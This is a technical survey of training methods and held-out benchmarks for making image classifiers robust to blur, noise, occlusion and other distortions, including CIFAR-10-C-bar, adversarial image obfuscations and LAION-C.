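*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, from January 2026, suggests that distorting a small share of the training images is enough to improve robustness. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ten times per setting, with between 0% and 100% of the images distorted. They tested Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white.

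Distorting 10% of the training images gave most of the gain. On test images with a blur of σ = 2, accuracy rose from about 20% to above 80% once 10% to 20% of the training images had the same blur. On test images with a fifth of the pixels turned black or white, accuracy rose from about 25% to about 91%. Accuracy on undistorted images stayed nearly constant at these shares, but fell sharply when most of the training images were strongly blurred.

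Each network was trained on one distortion at one strength and tested on exactly that distortion, so the study does not show that several small shares work together. If they do, a training set could have 15% blurred, 15% noisy, 15% partly covered and 15% pixelated images and still leave 40% undistorted. This mixture would be reasonable to try in addition to TrivialAugment, with each class represented equally in every group. Accuracy on contrast and fog would show whether the noisy share is too large.

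### Learning from a teacher that sees clean images

When almost every image will be badly degraded, accuracy on clean images matters less, and distillation becomes an attractive alternative. Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, start with two identical copies of a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of images. The teacher copy receives the clean photograph and stays fixed, while the student copy receives a distorted version and learns to produce the same internal values as the teacher.

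The training loss compares them at three levels:

$$\mathcal L=\|h_S-h_T\|^2+\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\|h_S^{\,p}-h_T^{\,p}\|^2+50\,\mathcal L_{\text{attention}}$$

The first term compares the student's summary of the whole image, h_S, with the teacher's, h_T. The second compares their summaries of each of the P patches into which the transformer divides the image. The third compares how much attention each model gives to each patch. This stage needs only pairs of clean and distorted images, without labels. The student then learns the classes from labelled distorted images.

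Alexis and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet classes. The comparison model started from the same transformer and went straight to labelled distorted images.

| Distortion of 224-pixel photographs | Direct training | With a clean teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of pixels blanked at random | 78.3 | 81.9 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.5 | 82.6 | 84.6 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 9 | 80.1 | 83.9 |

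The gains of two to four points are modest but well above the variation the researchers measured by redrawing the random distortions. Most of the benefit comes from the first term of the loss. With that term alone, accuracy on blurred images was 83.6%, 0.4 points lower than with all three terms.

An older method that also learns from a clean teacher did better on blanked pixels, at 83.9%, and worse on noise and blur. It used a convolutional network that had been pretrained differently, so the comparison is weak evidence of which kind of network suits the method.

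On blurred CIFAR-10 images, Alexis and colleagues reached 97.0% accuracy, compared with 95.9% for direct training. If they blurred the images after enlarging them to the transformer's input size of 224 pixels, the result is less impressive than it seems, because σ = 9 then corresponds to about 1.3 pixels on the original image, slightly more than CIFAR-10-C's maximum. Similarly, blanking 90% of the enlarged image would leave about five visible pixels for every original one.

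The teacher helped much more on STL-10, which has ten classes of 96-pixel images and only 5,000 labelled training images. With 90% of the pixels blanked, accuracy was 91.0% with the teacher and 69.5% without. Learning from a clean teacher therefore looks most useful when labels are scarce, although the student's earlier training on distorted ImageNet photographs may account for part of the gain.

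The main limitation is that each distortion needs its own student. That suits a microscope with a known blur, but a phone camera would need either a way to choose between students or a single student trained on mixed distortions, which Alexis and colleagues leave to future work.

### Training methods by distortion

The table compares each method with flips and crops alone. "Helps" and "harms" mean a change of more than about two points where figures for CIFAR-10 exist. "Mixed" means the result depends on the type of distortion or the dataset, and a dash means no clear evidence. The results for blurred training images and the one for Cutout come from larger photographs. All the occlusion results are for artificial covers, and CutMix did not help when real objects blocked the view.

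| Training method | Noise | Blur | Occlusion | Pixelation | Contrast | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | Helps | Mixed | – | Helps | Harms | Harms |
| Adversarial training | Helps | Mixed | Harms | Helps | Harms | Harms |
| Low-pass filter | Helps | Helps | – | Helps | Harms | Harms |
| Blurred training images | Helps | Helps | No clear gain | Helps | No clear gain | No clear gain |
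| Cutout | – | – | Helps | – | – | – |
| CutMix | Harms | – | Helps | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | Helps | Helps | – | Mixed | Helps | Helps |
| AugMix | Helps | Helps | No clear gain | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | Helps | Helps | – | Helps | Helps | No clear gain |

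## Testing on distortions that were absent from training

A network may do well on CIFAR-10-C because it copes with unfamiliar distortions in general, or because its training images happened to look like the benchmark's. Distinguishing these explanations requires more than the score on that benchmark. It requires held-out distortions, which appear in the test but not in training. These must also look different from the training images, and leaving operations with the same name out of training does not guarantee that.

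### Networks trained on a single distortion

In the second half of their 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted photographs from the same 16 everyday categories they had shown to people. They trained each network on one kind of distortion, with a random strength for each image. The table gives accuracies at an intermediate strength.

| Test images | People | Network trained on ordinary photographs | Network trained on the same distortion |
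|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, σ = 7 pixels | 49.8 | 21.1 | 92.6 |
| Contrast reduced to 5% | 47.6 | 13.1 | 89.4 |
| Uniform noise | 45.6 | 6.2 | 80.3 |
| Only fine detail left | 48.5 | 18.9 | 78.4 |
| Scrambled phase | 57.4 | 23.3 | 81.4 |
| Rotation by 90° | 78.5 | 36.5 | 89.0 |

Every specialised network beat people by 10 to 43 points on the distortion it was trained on, although people saw each image only briefly. A standard network can evidently learn to handle even strong distortions if it trains on them.

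The same networks often failed on other distortions. The blur-trained network scored 7.3% on uniform noise, barely above the 6.25% expected from guessing. On images with only fine detail, it scored 11.9%, seven points below the ordinary network. It improved on low contrast (39.8%) and scrambled phase (46.6%), so the benefits of training on blur carried over to some other distortions, but not reliably.

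The network trained on uniform noise did even worse, scoring 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, which looks much like uniform noise to people, and 8.1% on ordinary colour photographs. Part of the reason may be that the researchers removed the colour and reduced the contrast to 30% before adding the noise, so the network had never trained on a colourful, high-contrast picture.

Networks trained on many distortions at once still did poorly on a distortion left out of training. One network trained on all the distortions except uniform noise, and another on all except salt-and-pepper noise. Both learned the distortions they trained on well, but scored 11.0% and 13.6% respectively on the noise left out. Networks trained on those two types of noise reached about 80%, and people scored 45.6% on uniform noise.

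Researchers still treat this kind of failure as established, and Alexis and colleagues list it among the reasons for their 2026 distillation method. But in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that well-tuned training with Gaussian and speckle noise generalised surprisingly well, matching the best earlier results on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50. Their test images may have been closer to the training images than those in the 2018 experiment, because ImageNet-C contains three types of noise and several other distortions of fine detail.

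### Leaving out one distortion at a time

A leave-one-out experiment trains a network on every distortion except one, tests it on the omitted one, and repeats this for each distortion. Two such experiments from 2019 gave very different results.

#### Handwritten digits

In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) used 31 distortions of MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained a simple convolutional network on clean digits, continued its training on 30 of the distortions, and tested it on the remaining one. Average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. When the training included all 31 distortions, it reached 98.0%.

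The average gain is small, but accuracy on individual distortions changed a lot in both directions. It rose from 56.3% to 87.4% on digits shifted away from the centre, but fell from 91.5% to 75.4% on digits crossed by a colour-inverted stripe and from 96.0% to 85.4% on resized digits. Mu and Gilmer chose 15 of the 31 distortions for their benchmark. Average accuracy on the 14 other than shifted digits fell slightly, from 93.1% to 92.5%.

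#### CIFAR-10-C

Yin and colleagues did the same with a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and got large gains. They report results for 13 distortions because a software problem kept them from applying snow and motion blur to the training images.

| Held-out distortion | Flips and crops | Trained on the other distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 94.5 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 93.7 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 93.4 |
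| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 90.2 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 85.0 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 90.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 90.6 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| Average of all 13 | 76.4 | 91.9 |

Clean accuracy averaged 95.5%, less than one point below the ordinary network's.

These figures somewhat overstate how well a network would cope in real use. The experiment used a separate network for each combination of test distortion and severity, and each network was trained on the other distortions at exactly the severity of its test. A real user has one network and doesn't know how severe the next distortion will be.

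#### Why the results differ

Similarity between distortions is a plausible explanation. When Yin and colleagues left out Gaussian blur, the training images still included defocus, zoom and glass blur, and when they left out shot noise, speckle and impulse noise remained. Results on fog and brightness, which have fewer similar distortions in the benchmark, hardly changed. Many of the digit distortions, such as the inverted stripe, have no similar distortion in their set, and Mu and Gilmer chose their 15 distortions partly to avoid groups on which networks perform alike.

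Similarity between the training and test distortions doesn't fully explain the results. The 31 digit distortions include Gaussian, defocus and zoom blur, yet training on all 31 raised accuracy on motion blur only from 93.7% to 94.7%. Training on motion blur itself gave 99.3%. Network size, the choice of severity and the extra training on an already trained network may all have contributed to the difference between the two experiments.

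### Measuring how similar two image changes are

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, directly tested the role of similarity between augmentations and distortions. They began by blending several altered copies of a picture, as AugMix does. If the copies differ only by a sideways shift, the blend resembles horizontal motion blur, though it is not called blur, because it averages each pixel with others to its left or right.

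One study trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each with one basic kind of image change, and tested them on motion blur. Networks trained with geometric changes did much better than the ordinary network, while those trained with colour changes did no better than it. None of the training included motion blur, as the usual rule against training on the test distortions requires.

#### Minimal sample distance

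To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues compare what two image changes do inside a network:

1. Train a network with flips and crops only, and use the values in its last hidden layer, $\hat f(x)$, as a description of image x.
2. Apply a change t to 100 training images and average how far it moves their descriptions:
$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right]$$
3. Do this for 100 random samples of a distortion c and average the results.
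4. Draw a large set A of random augmentations, 100,000 in their experiments, and find the one closest to that average:
$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\left\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\right\|$$

The result is the minimal sample distance. Suppose the description had only two numbers and the distortion moved it by (4, 0). If three sampled augmentations moved it by (0, 1), (0, −2) and (3.5, 0), the minimal sample distance would be 0.5, the distance to the last one. The distance to the average of the three would be about 2.9.

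The minimal sample distance is a better choice than the distance between the averages because a network can learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise. The minimal sample distance followed the same pattern, while the distance between the averages grew steadily as the share of noisy images fell.

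#### The 512 augmentation schemes

A broader test used nine basic augmentation operations, five geometric and four involving colour. Including or omitting each one gives 2⁹ = 512 possible schemes. A WRN-40-2 was trained with each scheme, and its error on CIFAR-10-C was compared with the scheme's distance from each distortion.

Classifiers trained with augmentation schemes closer to a distortion generally had a lower error on it. The rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 distortions, including 0.90 for impulse noise, 0.86 for motion blur and 0.83 for defocus blur. Adding sideways shifts to a scheme brought it closer to motion blur, and adding solarisation, which inverts bright pixels, brought it closer to impulse noise.

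The three exceptions were brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness varies too much between photographs for their averaged description to capture it. Fog had a correlation of 0.68 across the 512 schemes, but AutoAugment's distance from fog did not predict its error on fog. The measure is therefore useful for blur and noise, but it poorly predicts which augmentation will help with pixelation.

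A correlation across schemes could also arise because a scheme with more operations usually comes closer to any given distortion, while its greater variety helps for other reasons.

Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 random image changes from AugMix, sorted them by their distance from the CIFAR-10-C distortions, and trained networks on selected subsets. Training on only about 100 of the closest changes improved performance by up to about one point over training on the full range. Training on the most distant changes lowered performance by about five points. All the changes came from the same operations, so the number of operations can't explain the difference.

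This also suggests that augmentations unlike the test distortion do little harm as long as training includes some that resemble it. Someone who doesn't know which distortions to expect can reasonably use a broad mixture, which does slightly worse on familiar distortions but is more likely to include something similar to an unfamiliar one.

*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) estimates the similarity of two distortions with an overlapping score between 0 and 1, which is high when training on either one makes a network robust to the other. The score measures transfer directly, but it requires training a separate network on each distortion, whereas the minimal sample distance needs only one trained network.

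### CIFAR-10-C-bar

If augmentations help partly because they resemble the benchmark's distortions, they should help less on distortions they don't resemble. To test this, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new distortions and selected the ten furthest from CIFAR-10-C, according to their description of image changes. They also made the two sets equally difficult, on average, for an ordinary network. They fixed this selection method before checking how any augmentation performed.

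The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10-C-bar, contains blue noise, brown noise, a checkerboard, circular motion blur, lines, ripples, a pinch-and-twirl warp, bright sparkles, inverse sparkles and chromatic aberration (the coloured fringes that a cheap lens produces). These are the average errors over ten training runs.

| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-10-C-bar | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
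| Flips and crops | 27.0 | 27.1 | 0.1 |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 6.8 |

All three augmentations still beat flips and crops on the new distortions. AutoAugment kept about 80% of its improvement, AugMix about 70% and Patch Gaussian a third. Patch Gaussian was better than AutoAugment on CIFAR-10-C but worse on the new distortions, so choosing between them on CIFAR-10-C alone would have meant picking the method that generalised less well.

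Even the remaining gain from Patch Gaussian comes from a single distortion. It reduced the error on blue noise from 42.9% to 9.0%, which is unsurprising because the method trains on noise. On the other nine distortions, its average error was 25.5%, against 25.4% for flips and crops. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that blue noise resembles impulse noise and that their measure may have overstated the distance between them. AugMix does not depend on blue noise in this way, since it reduced the average error on the other nine distortions to 16.7%.

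On ImageNet and a matching set called ImageNet-C-bar, five models that owe their robustness mainly to their design or to more data showed no consistent loss, so the new distortions are not simply harder for every robust network. Training on images in the style of paintings also did worse on the new set, although these images don't obviously resemble any of the old distortions. Similarity between training images and test distortions therefore doesn't explain the results for every augmentation. Mintun and colleagues think training on painting-style images may help mainly with changes in fine detail, which are rarer in the new set.

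#### Methods that CIFAR-10-C undervalues

An unrepresentative benchmark can also make a useful method look worthless. Siedel and colleagues tested their networks on both datasets in 2025. The table shows the accuracy gain over their baseline in percentage points.

| Training | Gain on CIFAR-10-C | Gain on CIFAR-10-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Random Erasing | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 3.1 | 9.8 |
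| Random Erasing and patches of noise | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| AugMix | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| TrivialAugment | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| TrivialAugment, Random Erasing and patches of noise | 20.2 | 15.6 |

Random Erasing barely helped on the standard distortions but gained almost eight points on the new ones, possibly because lines and checkerboards cover parts of the picture. Adding patches of noise, which helped a lot on CIFAR-10-C, gained only three more points on the new set. The simple combination in the last row is the best of these methods on both sets, which strengthens the case for using it as a starting point.

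Siedel and colleagues' best network scored 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 88.4% on CIFAR-10-C-bar. The lower figure is a better estimate of how well the network would do on a distortion that nobody planned for, though the ten artificial distortions in CIFAR-10-C-bar can't represent all of them.

### Obfuscated images

People who want to post banned pictures sometimes alter them to get past automatic filters while keeping the content recognisable to people. Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*, imitated this by applying 22 strong transformations to ImageNet photographs, such as overlaid icons, swirls, shifted lines and style transfer. They tuned the strength by eye, allowing at most two unrecognisable pictures in a sample of 50.

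Nineteen of the transformations are available for training, and three are held out:

- a grey version of the photograph under a nearly opaque coloured pattern
- triangular areas with different reductions in contrast
- the photograph placed in perspective inside another picture, for example on the screen of a phone

The main score counts a photograph as correct only if the network recognises it under all three distortions. This imitates an attacker who tries several methods until one works. A network with 80% accuracy on each distortion could score from 40% to 80%, depending on how often its errors fall on the same photographs.

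Even small networks learned the 19 training transformations well, but this training had limited benefit for the three held-out transformations. When Stimberg and colleagues added training transformations one at a time, accuracy on the held-out ones jumped after certain additions and otherwise stayed flat. Adding shifted lines, for example, improved accuracy on the coloured pattern. Training on more distortions evidently helps only if some of them are relevant to the held-out ones.

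Training on seemingly similar distortions did not always help much. Training on changes of perspective, or on photographs pasted into other pictures, brought only small gains on the held-out transformation that combines the two. Transfer could also be stronger in one direction than the other, which a single number for the similarity of two distortions can't express. Training on photographs pasted into other pictures raised accuracy by more than 30 points on photographs pasted over a blurred copy of themselves, but training on the second distortion raised accuracy on the first by less than ten points.

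Among seven general augmentations, only CutMix and Mixup helped with all three held-out transformations, and Mixup helped most overall. AugMix helped a lot with the triangles but not with the perspective picture. Larger models trained on more data did better than a 200-layer ResNet trained on all 19 transformations, even though they had trained on none of the 19. The best, a vision transformer, recognised about 62% of the photographs under all three held-out transformations.

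### New distortions for models trained on web images

A distortion is held out only if it is absent from all the training data, including data from any earlier training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that training sets of hundreds of millions of web pictures already contain many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed examples. They easily found such pictures in LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, by searching for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions. A high ImageNet-C score from a model trained on such data is therefore weak evidence that it can handle new distortions.

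One benchmark uses six distortions that should be rare even on the web. They rebuild the photograph from small pictures, rebuild it from bent vertical lines, break it up with digital glitches, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with stickers, or make neighbouring squares alternately lighter and darker. The benchmark has 16 categories and applies each distortion at five strengths. At the highest strength, either people or a standard vision transformer can only guess.

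Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to view each image. The best of 58 models generally matched or beat the best person, and did much better on shapes, stickers and alternating brightness. People remained competitive on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines. This is a big change from the 2018 experiment, and it suggests that large models now handle unfamiliar distortions better, as well as common ones.

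Training on the exact distortions raised one large vision transformer's accuracy from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, while its accuracy on undistorted photographs stayed above 99%. Li and colleagues ran this test to show that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify them, and they ask others not to train on the benchmark.

CIFAR-10-C's distortions can still be new to a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10's photographs, but may not be to a large pretrained model adapted to CIFAR-10.

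### A procedure for splitting the distortions

Mintun and colleagues propose splitting distortions into separate groups for training, validation and testing, as researchers normally do with images. The common shortcut is to train on CIFAR-10-C's 15 standard types and test on its four extras. *BIRD* (2025), a method for passing robustness from one network to another, uses this split. Mintun and colleagues consider the extras too similar to the standard types for this purpose, because speckle noise is close to shot noise and Gaussian blur is close to defocus blur.

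The following procedure uses their idea. The grouping is a suggestion based on the experiments above.

1. **List everything the network trains on.** Include the separate operations inside AutoAugment, AugMix or TrivialAugment, and any data from earlier training.

2. **Group the distortions by similarity.** Compare what they do to the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, then look at examples, since the measure is unreliable for brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression. Keep each group together. If Gaussian blur is in training, defocus blur can't serve as a held-out distortion.

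3. **Assign whole groups to training, validation or testing.** For a network that has to cope with blur, noise, covered objects and low resolution, the split might be:

| Use | Distortions |
|---|---|
| Training | All blurs, all noise except brown noise, pixelation, JPEG compression, square occlusion, lines, checkerboard |
| Validation | Fog, frost, snow, contrast, brightness, brown noise |
| Testing | Elastic stretching, ripples, pinch and twirl, both kinds of sparkles, chromatic aberration |

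The training row lists what the network may train on, so if TrivialAugment changes brightness and contrast during training, they belong in that row too.

4. **Choose the augmentation on the validation group.** Apply those distortions to photographs set aside from the training set. Yin and colleagues warn that repeated tuning can overfit even to held-out distortions, so leave the test group alone until the choice is final.

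5. **Report the worst result as well as the mean.** On CIFAR-10-C-bar, Patch Gaussian lowered the mean error, but its error on its worst distortion was 59.5% (chromatic aberration), against 43.3% for flips and crops on theirs (inverse sparkles). AugMix improved both, with a worst error of 30.3%. If a single failure would be costly, also report the share of photographs that the network classifies correctly under every test distortion.

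6. **Repeat the experiment with a different split.** Six test distortions are a very small sample, and one of them can decide the average, as blue noise did for Patch Gaussian. If two augmentations change places when the groups do, the evidence is too weak to call either one more general.
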